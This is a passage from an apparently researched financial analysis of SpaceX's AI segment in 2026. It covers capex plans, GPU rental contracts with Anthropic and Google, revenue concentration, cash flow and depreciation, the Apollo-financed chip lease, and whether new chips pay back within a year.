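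SpaceX did not break this range down by segment. If Super Intelligence keeps its 84% share, AI capex for the quarter will be between $29 billion and $34 billion, more than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. Capex for all of 2026 would be between $83 billion and $88 billion, at least four times the 2025 total.

The plan fits how fast SpaceX says it is installing chips. Johnsen expected SpaceX to have almost 2 gigawatts when October ended and between 2.5 and 3 at the close of the year. That would add 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts in the fourth quarter, compared with 0.3 in the third. In August, the year-end target was just over 2 gigawatts. SpaceX says it needs the extra capacity for itself and for outside customers, and Johnsen says new chips earn back their cost in less than a year.

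The plan for 2027 is larger still. Musk said in October that he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. In August he had spoken of a figure closer to 10 than to 5. Cape Fear Advisors estimates a minimum cost of about $22.5 billion per gigawatt. It took the low end of the fourth-quarter plan, $35 billion, assumed that 84% goes to AI, and divided the result by the largest planned addition, 1.3 gigawatts. At that price, ten more gigawatts would cost $225 billion, nearly six times what SpaceX spent on AI in the first nine months of 2026.

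The calculation deliberately uses the most favourable reading of every number, so 13 gigawatts will probably cost more. It is less certain that SpaceX will reach 13 gigawatts. Hargreaves Lansdown considers SpaceX probably the best in the world at building on this scale but still calls ten gigawatts in one year "a massive ask", because the company needs land, power and chips as well as money. If SpaceX falls behind, it will either spend less in 2027 than the calculation implies or spend the money and wait longer for the capacity.

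### Other large spenders

On the day SpaceX listed in June, a CNBC reporter asked Shotwell whether the company would need to spend as much on AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Dagens PS, she answered that SpaceX used its computing power quite efficiently and probably would not need to invest quite as much. SpaceX put $15.8 billion into AI in the quarter that ended that month.

SpaceX's capex is easier to compare with that of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which build data centres on a huge scale, than with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power. Rent is a running cost for the tenant, while the chips appear in the owner's capex. Anthropic rents some of its computing power from SpaceX.

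Those four will together spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Kiplinger's *SpaceX’s Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending*. That is an average of at least $175 billion per company, or about $44 billion a quarter. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter, a little under half of that quarterly average, and its planned fourth-quarter spending would be 80% to 91% of it. The average doesn't show differences between the four companies or any increase during the year, and their totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

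Kiplinger also cites an S&P Global estimate that SpaceX's capex would be nearly $70 billion in 2026 and nearly $200 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is out of date. It matches what SpaceX would have spent if the fourth quarter had resembled the third, but the October plan puts the year's total at least $13 billion higher. The 2027 figure is above the four companies' average spending this year, though Kiplinger expects them to spend a lot more in the coming years as well.

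SpaceX is doing this with a much smaller business. Its capex equalled 134% of its revenue in the third quarter, down from 235% in the second. The ratio fell because revenue nearly doubled while capex barely rose. If SpaceX carries out its spending plan for the fourth quarter, the ratio will rise again unless revenue reaches at least $26 billion.

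## How the AI business earns money by renting out computing power

An AI laboratory trains its own models and sells access to them, usually by subscription or by the amount of text a customer sends and receives. It does well if its models are better than its rivals'. A company that rents out computing power sells time on chips it owns, and the customer decides what to run. This business does well if chips are scarce, whatever the quality of the company's own models.

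SpaceX develops its own AI and rents out computing power, but most of its AI revenue comes from renting. Its customers include the start-up Reflection AI and two rivals, Anthropic and Google, which along with OpenAI have so far overshadowed SpaceX's Grok. The Reuters report carried by KSL describes SpaceX's AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than to an AI laboratory's. In August, The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* called SpaceX a "neocloud", the industry's word for a company that mainly rents out AI chips.

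SpaceX can use each chip it installs for Grok or rent it out. On the August earnings call, Musk guessed that training Grok would take about 10% of the company's computing power and said he expected that share to fall, according to the transcript SpaceX published. The rest would go to customers who rent it and to inference, which is using a trained model to answer users' requests.

### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

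In these contracts, the customer reserves a set number of chips for a fixed monthly fee, whether or not it uses them. The customer pays less during the first weeks, while the provider connects everything. It then pays the full fee until the contract's end date, unless either side gives notice to end it early.

SpaceX signed a deal in May 2026 to rent computing power to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The deal covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in Colossus and Colossus II, plus ordinary processors, storage and networking, according to SpaceX's June prospectus. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data. It will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

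Google followed on 5 June, a week before SpaceX's shares began trading. It agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, and a lower fee before then, according to SpaceX's filing, cited in Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) puts the total at $30 billion.

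| | Anthropic, May 2026 | Google, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Reduced fee | May and June 2026 | until end of September 2026 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if the contract runs its full length | nearly $45 billion | about $30 billion |
| Either side may give 90 days' notice | after the first three months | after 31 December 2026 |
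| Rent for the six months before the earliest exit | at most $7.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

The last two rows matter more than the end dates because they show how soon each customer can leave. Anthropic could not give notice for the first three months and then had to pay for another 90 days, so only about six months of its three-year contract were certain when it signed. Google can give notice at the start of January 2027 and leave at the end of March, after six months at the full fee.

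Together the two contracts are worth about $75 billion on paper, but only about $13 billion of that was firm. SpaceX seems to count them similarly. SiliconANGLE reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter, less than a fifth of the $75 billion.

Some accounts describe Anthropic's contract as easier to leave than it is because they rely on the first public version of the prospectus, from 20 May, which Willison (2026) quotes. That version includes the 90 days' notice but no minimum period. SpaceX added the three-month minimum in the 3 June version.

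Google also obtained protection against late delivery. If SpaceX had not supplied the chips by 30 September or within a one-month grace period, Google could cancel or accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee, according to Particle News's summary of the filing. The contract appears to have survived, as Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) still described Google on 1 November as a tenant paying about $920 million a month.

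Google may not intend to stay until 2029. A spokesperson called the contract a "short-term, timely agreement" to bridge a gap in capacity for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. Google also owns about 5% of SpaceX, so it had an interest in good news just before the listing. This calls for some caution about the contract's timing and length, though publicity alone probably doesn't explain payments of $920 million a month.

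### Who bears the cost if a tenant leaves

SpaceX bears the financial risk because it has already bought the chips. For each of Google's GPUs, the fee comes to about $8,400 a month, or $50,000 over the six firm months. Each GPU costs SpaceX roughly $42,000 to $100,000, including its share of the building and the power supply, based on Hargreaves Lansdown's figure of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt and Cape Fear Advisors' figure of 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per processor.

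If Google left in March, SpaceX would therefore have collected between half the cost of the equipment and slightly more than all of it, before paying for electricity and staff. A full year's rent would be about $100,000, which is broadly consistent with Johnsen's statement that new chips earn back their cost in less than a year, but Google has promised to rent for only half a year.

If Google leaves and rents have risen by then, SpaceX can rent the same chips to another customer for more. If rents have fallen, SpaceX must accept less or leave the chips idle, while their depreciation continues to reduce its profit.

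SpaceX, like its tenants, can end the contracts with 90 days' notice. In its prospectus, it presents this as an advantage because it can take chips back for its own projects. Either side could also threaten to give notice in order to renegotiate the rent, so a fixed fee cannot stay far from the market price for long. This may explain why Musk said on the October call that SpaceX rents out computing power at more or less the spot price, the price for immediate delivery, even though the contracts run to 2029. The German article *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie besorgt* compares his remark with the fixed terms and concludes that the reliability of the revenue depends on how binding the commitments are.

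### The contracts since June

After the June listing, SpaceX added Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-source models, as a customer. The deal is reportedly worth $6.3 billion, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic's contract had the same termination terms in the prospectus, so SpaceX seems to be using them as a standard.

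In the first weeks of the third quarter, SpaceX also signed contracts worth $6.7 billion for six months of service starting in October. That averages $1.1 billion a month, more than Google pays. Johnsen announced the contracts on the August call without naming the customers, and said each new agreement was more favourable to SpaceX than the last.

Six months is very short for equipment that lasts several years, but Google's earlier contract, which runs for 33 months at the full fee, also guarantees only six of them.

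In the largest change, Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029, nearly three times the original total, according to documents for Anthropic's planned share sale. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, compared with $1.25 billion under the May terms.

Infobae reports that the commitment now covers two contracts, and that Anthropic can end each with 90 days' notice, one from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. The prospectus terms allowed it to give notice from about August 2026, so the two companies have probably since agreed on longer minimum periods in return for more capacity or a different price.

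Even so, Anthropic could be out of both contracts by the end of June 2027. From December until then it would pay at most $22 billion, less than a fifth of the disclosed maximum of $120.5 billion.

### One customer pays a third of the revenue

American companies must disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of their revenue, but they need not name the customer. In the second quarter, an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to The Next Web. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Customer B's share rose to 34.5% in the third quarter, and that another buyer, "Customer A", supplied 16.6%.

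Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing one anonymous source. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not reply. The figures support the identification. Customer B accounted for 19.5% of second-quarter revenue, or $1.52 billion, close to the $1.6 billion SpaceX attributed to its new computing contracts, which then came almost entirely from Anthropic. The $1.52 billion is about 60% of the $2.5 billion Anthropic would have paid for two months at the full fee, which is plausible for a ramp-up.

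Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, or $5.03 billion. The May contract would have brought in only $3.75 billion, so Anthropic must have started paying for additional capacity before the end of September.

Anthropic paid SpaceX nothing a year earlier, so its $5.03 billion accounts for 56% of the $9.0 billion increase in SpaceX's quarterly revenue. Without that money, revenue would have risen 71%, to $9.5 billion, instead of 161%. The comparison is harsh, since SpaceX could have rented at least some of the chips to another customer.

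Customer A may be the US government, if SpaceX counts federal agencies as one customer. Infobae notes that these agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and were its biggest customer until Anthropic overtook them. Musk expects NASA alone to account for less than 5% of revenue in 2026.

SpaceX will probably depend on Anthropic even more by the end of the year. It forecasts annualised revenue of $100 billion in December, or about $8.3 billion for the month. Anthropic's $3.1 billion would be 37% of that. Google's $920 million would be 11%, above the 10% disclosure threshold for the month. In the third quarter, when Google was still paying the reduced fee, only Customers A and B exceeded 10%.

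### What Grok, X and Cursor bring in

SpaceX reports Cursor's revenue separately but combines revenue from renting out computing power with subscriptions to Grok and X, so only part of the segment's $7.56 billion can be broken down by source with any confidence.

| Source of AI revenue, Q3 2026 | $ billion | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic | 5.03 | 67% | Customer B's share of company revenue |
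| Cursor, from 14 August | 0.61 | 8% | SpaceX's figure |
| Advertising on X | about 0.5 | 6% | quarterly average for late 2025 |
| Other tenants, and subscriptions to Grok and X | about 1.4 | 19% | remainder |

The advertising estimate assumes that advertising sales have stayed near their late 2025 level, which fits the fact that advertising contributed very little to the segment's growth. In the second half of 2025, before the rental contracts, the segment earned just under $0.4 billion a quarter from everything except advertising, mostly subscriptions. If it still earns at least that much, Google, Reflection AI and any other tenants paid at most $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Total rent made up between two thirds and four fifths of AI revenue.

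Grok and X are also growing, but on a smaller scale than the computing contracts. In the second quarter, the segment's revenue outside the new contracts was about $0.96 billion, roughly 30% more than its whole revenue a year earlier. Johnsen attributed the segment's growth to subscriptions to Grok and X as well as the contracts, and said advertising had grown 7% from the first quarter. Shotwell said on the same call that customers' use of Grok had tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 in July. She measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but gave neither the starting level nor the revenue, so Grok's use may still be small.

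Growth in AI revenue is poor evidence of Grok's success, because SpaceX could triple this revenue without adding a single Grok subscriber. In the third quarter, revenue from solutions and infrastructure, the line that contains both rent and subscriptions, nearly tripled. It grew 192% from the second quarter even without Cursor, Johnsen said in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*.

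### Whether rents are rising

The contracts of May and June suggest a steep increase. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,800 a month per GPU and Google about $8,400, as Root, in *Inside Alphabet's Massive $920 Million Monthly AI Deal With SpaceX*, calculated. Per hour, that is roughly $5.30 and $11.50. Root concluded that the price of AI computing seemed to be going up. (He gives Anthropic's monthly fee as $1.5 billion, but his $3,800 matches the correct figure of $1.25 billion.)

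The comparison overstates the increase if the chips differ. Anthropic rents chips in both data centres, including the original Colossus with its older processors. Google may have reserved newer ones, which do much more work per hour. Anthropic also rented three times as many chips, and large buyers usually get a discount.

SpaceX's managers prefer to quote rents per watt of computing capacity. This corrects for some of this difference because stronger chips draw more power. In August, Musk guessed that Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. By October, Johnsen put prices slightly above the top of that range. Both figures are presumably annual. Google's annual fee of $11 billion comes to $50 to $72 per watt if its processors draw as much power as Cape Fear Advisors estimates. On the same assumption, Anthropic's original contract comes to only $23 to $33 per watt,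 though the true figure is probably higher because its older chips draw less power.

A better test of rising prices is what the same chip earns at different times. Musk said in October that Nvidia's H100, a processor from an earlier generation, now rents for more than it did when it was new, and that SpaceX's contracts "are renewing at higher dollars per watt"—

more rent, in other words, for the same machines. If so, the old chips are holding their value better than the depreciation in SpaceX's accounts implies. Brett Winton of the investment firm ARK drew the same conclusion about renewals and added that rents above $50 billion per gigawatt exceeded what ARK had assumed.

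However, Musk is the seller, and Winton was commenting on Musk's account. The tenants' actions are stronger evidence. Anthropic more than doubled its monthly commitment within half a year of signing. Google rented from a competitor even though it designs its own AI chips and runs some of the world's largest data centres.

### Whether the tenants can keep paying

SpaceX rents computing power to other AI companies, so its rental income depends on their ability to pay. From December, Anthropic will owe SpaceX about $37 billion a year, and it also rents from smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic can pay with sales revenue or investors' money, but investors' money can run out, so in the long run the rent has to come from Claude's paying customers.

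It also matters who those customers are. If many are technology companies that depend on investors' money too, a loss of confidence in AI would hit them first, then Anthropic, then SpaceX. Sales to banks, manufacturers or hospitals would be more reliable, because such firms earn their money elsewhere. The technology industry alone may not be a large enough market for data centres on the scale SpaceX plans.

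Google can pay its rent from its advertising business even if its AI products disappoint. It rented the chips because businesses wanted more of Gemini Enterprise than it could supply, which is some evidence of demand from outside the AI industry. Reflection AI is a young company that specialises in open models, which users can generally run without paying the developer, so it probably relies more on investors to pay its rent.

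Musk wrote on X that debt markets had almost completely stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, Infobae reports. He was commenting on the debts of CoreWeave, another neocloud, and predicted that many of the more than 200 companies in the field would fail. He pointed out that SpaceX also has Starlink and its rockets.

Starlink's revenue is a good reason to think SpaceX can still borrow. SpaceX may even gain if weaker competitors fail and fewer new data centres open. But Starlink's revenue doesn't help Anthropic pay its rent, and lenders could be just as reluctant to fund an AI company that needs outside money.

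SpaceX's main reply is that it could easily replace a departing tenant. Musk said in October that the company could rent out its computing power "several times over" and that every large cloud company was asking for more. SpaceX had looked for outside capacity to run some of its inference, which would have freed its own chips for training. It found no Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips available, not even old H100s. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management took the results as a sign that fears of a glut were "off base", according to Asianet Newsable.

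In August, Musk said that memory chips were the bottleneck, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. That gap would be a reason to expect the shortage to last. But the demand figure is his own estimate, and demand at today's prices depends on the same AI companies' ability to pay.

Scarcity protects SpaceX well if one tenant leaves for its own reasons, such as Anthropic finishing data centres elsewhere, but much less if AI companies in general earn less than they expected, because the companies waiting for chips are mostly AI companies too. In *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, the broker Hargreaves Lansdown expects the AI business to thrive in the short term, while computing power stays scarce, but finds longer-term figures hard to rely on.

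The short contracts make this risk more immediate. Google can give notice from January 2027, Anthropic from January and March, and the six-month contracts that began in October run out around the end of March. SpaceX could have to renegotiate the contracts behind most of its rental income in the first half of 2027, while it is trying to add ten gigawatts of new capacity.

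## Whether the quarter's profit paid for the spending

SpaceX's operations brought in about $9.6 billion of cash in the third quarter, roughly half of what the company spent on chips, buildings, rockets and satellites. The other $10.0 billion came from money that investors had supplied in June. Analysts had expected a cash outflow of $8.0 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. SpaceX could still report a net profit of $4.4 billion for the quarter because it pays for chips upfront but deducts their cost from profit gradually.

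### From revenue to net income

Freedom Bunker reports that SpaceX had operating costs of $11.78 billion in the quarter, which left operating income of $2.79 billion. A year earlier, the company had an operating loss of $273 million. Net income was $1.6 billion higher than operating income, mostly because of two items.

| Q3 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 14.58 |
| Costs of running the business | −11.78 |
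| **Operating income** | **2.79** |
| Other income | about 1.0 |
| Tax benefit | 0.39 |
| Remainder | about 0.2 |
| **Net income** | **4.40** |

The remainder reflects published items that don't quite add up. Net income was $4.40 billion after a tax benefit of $0.39 billion, so profit before tax was $4.01 billion, and the items between operating income and tax must have added $1.22 billion. The missing $0.2 billion is probably interest or another financial item not included in the rounded $1 billion.

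Interest on the money from the listing may account for much of the $1.22 billion. SpaceX held $100 billion of cash and securities at the end of June and about $90 billion at the end of September. At an assumed 4% a year, those holdings would earn $0.9 billion to $1.0 billion in a quarter. The bonds that SpaceX sold in June cost it nearly $0.4 billion a quarter, so some of the other income must have come from something else, such as gains on investments. Such gains can turn into losses, and the interest will shrink as SpaceX spends the cash.

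The tax benefit is also unlikely to last if SpaceX stays profitable. At the US federal rate of 21%, the company would have owed about $0.8 billion on its pre-tax profit, and net income would have been $3.2 billion.

In 2025, SpaceX's net loss of $4.9 billion was larger than its operating loss of $2.6 billion, mainly because of $1.9 billion in interest and $0.7 billion in tax, according to Stock Analysis' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)*.

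Operating income beat the forecast of $2.24 billion by about $0.55 billion, and net income beat the $1.57 billion forecast that CNA cites by $2.8 billion. Business operations therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the amount by which net income beat its forecast.

Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* gives earnings per share of 35 cents, or 45 cents after adjustments. Across all shares, the difference is about $1.3 billion, close to the $1.2 billion of share-based pay that SpaceX recorded in connection with Cursor, so the adjusted figure probably excludes that pay. Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026) calls the 35 cents adjusted, which seems to be a mistake.

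### Which segments made the profit

Connectivity, the segment that includes Starlink, produced 85% of SpaceX's operating income and 36% of its revenue. The Super Intelligence segment made a small profit, and the Space segment roughly broke even.

| Q3 2026, $ billion | Operating income | Adjusted EBITDA | Adjusted EBITDA minus capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 2.37 | 3.50 | 1.96 |
| Super Intelligence | 0.43 | 4.95 | −11.49 |
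| Space | −0.01 | 0.36 | −1.25 |
| Whole company | 2.79 | 8.81 | −10.78 |

Space's operating income and Super Intelligence's adjusted EBITDA are calculated by subtracting the other segments from the company total. Teslarati gives the latter as $5 billion.

Connectivity's operating income doubled in a year, from about $1.2 billion. Super Intelligence moved from a loss to a profit, a larger gain of $2.1 billion that accounted for about 70% of the improvement in the company's operating income. Space fell from a profit of roughly $0.2 billion to a loss of about $10 million.

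Super Intelligence made a profit of $431 million after deducting $1.2 billion of share-based pay tied to Cursor. Without that charge, its operating income would have been $1.6 billion, or 22% of its revenue instead of 6%. Paying people in shares uses no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The charge will recur to the extent that Cursor's staff receive their shares over several years.

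The last column of the table shows roughly how much cash each segment produced or used. In the third quarter, Connectivity had about $2.0 billion left after its own capex. Space used $1.25 billion of that, and the remaining $0.7 billion covered 6% of the AI segment's shortfall. CNA describes Starlink as the main financial engine behind Musk's AI ambitions, which was fair while the AI business was small but doesn't fit this quarter.

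### From profit to a cash outflow

Adjusted EBITDA adds back costs that did not use cash in the quarter, so it is a convenient place to start.

| Q3 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating income | 2.8 |
| Depreciation, share-based pay and other items added back | 6.0 |
| **Adjusted EBITDA** | **8.8** |
| Interest, tax and differences in the timing of payments | about 0.8 |
| **Cash from operations** | **about 9.6** |
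| Capital expenditure | −19.6 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−10.0** |

Cash from operations, calculated by adding capex back to free cash flow, was slightly higher than adjusted EBITDA. This can happen when a company earns interest, collects money from customers early or pays its bills late.

Delaying payments to suppliers probably made SpaceX's cash result look better. The amount it owed them grew by $5.0 billion during the quarter. If that amount had stayed level, SpaceX would have paid out about $15 billion more than it took in. It will have to pay those bills eventually.

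Operations are nonetheless bringing in far more cash than at the start of the year. In the first quarter they produced $1.05 billion, against capex of $10.11 billion, according to Weiss Ratings. Cash from operations has since grown about ninefold while capex has nearly doubled, so the quarterly shortfall rose only from $9.1 billion to $10.0 billion.

The comparison with the previous year is less favourable, because the gap between capex and adjusted EBITDA widened from $4.7 billion to $10.8 billion. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3, driven by Super Intelligence* reports adjusted EBITDA of $2.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025. That figure had quadrupled a year later, but capex rose by more in dollars because it started from a much higher level.

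### Depreciation still to come

SpaceX's operating income reflects only a fraction of its current spending. Of the $6.0 billion added back to reach adjusted EBITDA, $1.2 billion was share-based pay related to Cursor. Depreciation and amortisation were therefore at most $4.8 billion, a quarter of capex for the period.

Depreciation and amortisation rose from $1.53 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.52 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and may have almost doubled in the following six months.

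Construction adds to the delay, because depreciation begins only when an asset enters service. A half-finished data centre adds no depreciation expense, and a chip that SpaceX switched on in mid-September reduced third-quarter profit by only two weeks' depreciation.

If the $16.4 billion of assets the AI segment bought in the third quarter lasts five years, it will add about $0.8 billion to costs every quarter until 2031, nearly twice the segment's third-quarter operating income. Buildings and power equipment last longer than chips, which lowers the figure. If chips lasted only three years, their quarterly cost would be two thirds higher.

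If the AI segment spends $29 billion to $34 billion in the fourth quarter, as SpaceX's guidance suggests, that alone will add $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion to quarterly depreciation, on the same assumption.

If a company's capital spending stays the same every year, its annual depreciation eventually equals that spending, however long its assets last. At the third quarter's rate of spending, depreciation alone would reach $19.6 billion a quarter, more than SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. To stay profitable, SpaceX needs revenue to grow well beyond its present level, even if it never raises its spending again.

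New chips add rental income as well as depreciation, so profit can keep rising. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that SpaceX expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, to dip in the fourth quarter. One possible reason is that new equipment starts to depreciate before tenants pay the full fee for it.

### Money from the listing and the bonds

Share buyers supplied most of the cash that SpaceX is now spending. The listing raised $85.7 billion after costs, finance chief Bret Johnsen said on the August call, according to SpaceX's transcript. That is about $12 billion more than the company had expected at the same price per share. The difference is close to the value of the extra 15% of shares that banks are usually allowed to sell when demand is strong.

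| Money raised in 2026 | $ billion | Yearly interest | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, June | 85.7 | none | general spending |
| Bonds, June | 25 | 5.855% on average | $20 billion to repay a loan |
| Notes for chips, November | 44 | 7.66% to 8.36% | Nvidia chips due in early 2027 |

At most $5 billion of the $25 billion that SpaceX raised from bonds in June could go towards the AI build-out. SpaceX used the other $20 billion to repay a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until the borrower arranges longer-term financing. The bridge loan had repaid older debts of X and xAI. Some of that debt dated from 2022, when banks lent $13 billion towards Musk's purchase of Twitter, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026).

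SpaceX's large interest saving came when it took over the debts of X and xAI, because it had a better credit rating. Those debts totaled $17.5 billion and cost $1.8 billion a year, while the bridge loan that replaced them cost about $0.9 billion a year at its March rate of 4.58%. Replacing the bridge loan with $25 billion of bonds raised the interest bill to $1.5 billion a year, but it gave SpaceX longer to repay, since the bonds run for 11.7 years on average. Outlook Business presents the bonds as a saving because it compares them with the original debts and leaves out the bridge loan.

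SpaceX had about $90 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, $10 billion less than in June, which matches the free cash outflow.

Two other figures, both close to $51 billion, are easy to confuse. Freedom Bunker reports $51.29 billion in cash and cash equivalents, which excludes longer-dated securities. It compares this with an analysts' estimate of $91.2 billion, making it look as if SpaceX fell $40 billion short, but the estimate almost certainly includes those securities. Hargreaves Lansdown's $51.0 billion is what would remain of the $90 billion if SpaceX repaid all its debts and leases, so SpaceX must have owed about $39 billion, including the June bonds.

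The planned fourth-quarter capex of $35 billion to $40 billion will reduce the reserve much faster. If operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, SpaceX will end the year with $60 billion to $65 billion. Higher rental income would raise that figure, and paying off suppliers would lower it. SpaceX also needs cash for radio frequencies. In the second quarter it paid $856 million under a credit agreement linked to its purchase of frequencies from the telecoms company EchoStar.

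Hargreaves Lansdown's analysts calculate that SpaceX needs to raise more money within six months of the October results, though on an optimistic view it could fund itself by 2028. Before the results, Freedom Bunker cited expectations that the company would use up almost $250 billion over three years.

### The $44 billion chip lease

Six days after the results, SpaceX announced that a company managed by the investment firm Apollo would buy about $40 billion of AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX. On 20 November, Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs priced $44 billion of notes to pay for the equipment. CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* reports that demand was strong enough for them to raise the amount. The chips are Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, and SpaceX expects them in the first half of 2027.

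Musk had already written on 25 October that SpaceX had "closed" the financing. But Fakti.bg's *SpaceX signs $40 billion deal with Nvidia* points out that the formal announcement described a binding commitment that still depended on conditions, with the final contract due by the end of the year. The article's title is also misleading, since SpaceX's contract is with Apollo's company, not Nvidia.

OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026) describes the terms in SpaceX's regulatory filing. Each batch of equipment is leased for 60 to 63 months. Every quarter, SpaceX pays one twentieth of the batch's cost in advance, plus fixed interest on the balance and some running expenses. If the whole $44 billion goes into equipment, the repayments will be $2.2 billion a quarter.

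The notes yield between 7.66% and 8.36%, according to *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* (Udinmwen, 2026). If SpaceX's lease carries similar rates, interest will add as much as $0.9 billion a quarter at first, bringing the quarterly total to about $3 billion. Over five years, the interest would total between $8 billion and $10 billion.

These rates are high for a company that could borrow at 5.855% in June. ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026) reports that the US government was paying 5.04% on ten-year debt in mid-November. However, SpaceX itself owes the June debt, while Apollo's company owes the money on these notes. Some of the notes are also subordinated, so their holders are paid only after the others, and the main security is a stock of chips that will lose value as newer ones appear.

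Press reports disagree on whether the lease counts as SpaceX's debt. A Bloomberg report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock In Focus* describes the structure as a way to keep the borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect its credit rating. But the filing calls the contract a finance lease, which American accounting rules require a company to record as a liability on its balance sheet. The notes will stay off SpaceX's books, but its obligation to pay for the chips will appear there once the chips arrive.

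The lease will have a stronger effect on free cash flow. Chips acquired through a finance lease do not count as capex, and the repayments count as financing, so only the interest reduces free cash flow. SpaceX could add $44 billion of chips in 2027 and report a much smaller outflow than if it had bought them. Depreciation will still reduce its operating income. A fair comparison with 2026 will require adding the leased equipment to capex.

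In the meantime, SpaceX has to pay for the fourth quarter's chips from its own reserve. Musk said the new money was mainly for chips arriving in the first half of 2027 and would not be "a major factor this quarter", according to Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*.

SpaceX says the lease covers a significant portion of the money its growth plans need. Ten more gigawatts in 2027 would cost at least $225 billion on the most favourable reading of SpaceX's own numbers, so the lease would cover at most a fifth. Together, the lease and the cash SpaceX will probably have left in December would cover just under half. The rest would have to come from tenants' rent or from further borrowing and share sales.

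### Whether new chips pay for themselves within a year

Johnsen's answer to such concerns is that SpaceX recovers the money quickly. In August he told analysts that the company was seeing "less than a one-year payback" on new computing capacity. He said capital was turning into revenue so fast that it could almost be counted as an ordinary cost of sales. Fakti.bg notes that the claim rests on SpaceX's internal estimates.

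The payback period is the time an investment takes to earn back its price. It equals the price divided by what the investment earns per year after running costs. A $100 machine that earns $50 a year after those costs has a payback period of two years.

Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $30 billion to $50 billion to build. To pay for itself within a year, it has to earn that much in rent, plus its running costs. Musk guessed in August that the new chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Because the two ranges are the same, Johnsen's claim can hold only with rents near the top of the range, building costs near the bottom, or some of both.

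SpaceX doesn't publish the running costs of its chip rental business, but the results of its Super Intelligence segment give a rough indication. Between the second and third quarters, the segment's revenue rose by $5.0 billion and its adjusted EBITDA by $3.8 billion, or 76 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. The other 24 cents also paid for Cursor and any increase in research on Grok, so chip rental alone probably leaves more than 76 cents. For each building cost, the true payback period should lie between the figures in the two columns.

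| Rent per gigawatt and year | Cost $30 billion: no running costs | Cost $30 billion: 24% running costs | Cost $50 billion: no running costs | Cost $50 billion: 24% running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 12 months | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| $50 billion | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| $70 billion | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months | 11 months |

Google's contract passes this test under most assumptions. Its rent of $50 billion to $72 billion a year per gigawatt covers the cost of the chips in 5 to 12 months excluding running costs, or 7 to 16 months including them. In October, Johnsen reported prices slightly above $50 per watt, which give a similar result.

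Anthropic's original contract mostly fails the test. Anthropic pays $23 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt, which gives a payback period of 11 to 26 months before running costs. However, some of the chips covered by the contract are older, and Johnsen was talking about new ones. Anthropic's larger commitment from December would be a better test, but we can't use it unless we know how much capacity it covers.

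So the claim is plausible for new chips rented at this autumn's prices, but it doesn't describe SpaceX's AI business as a whole. Tenants paid $5.0 billion to $6.1 billion in the third quarter, when SpaceX had about 1.55 gigawatts installed on average. That comes to $13 billion to $16 billion a year per gigawatt, less than half of what a one-year payback requires even at the lowest building cost. SpaceX uses some of its chips for Grok, tenants on older contracts pay less, and some capacity was too new to have earned a full quarter's rent.

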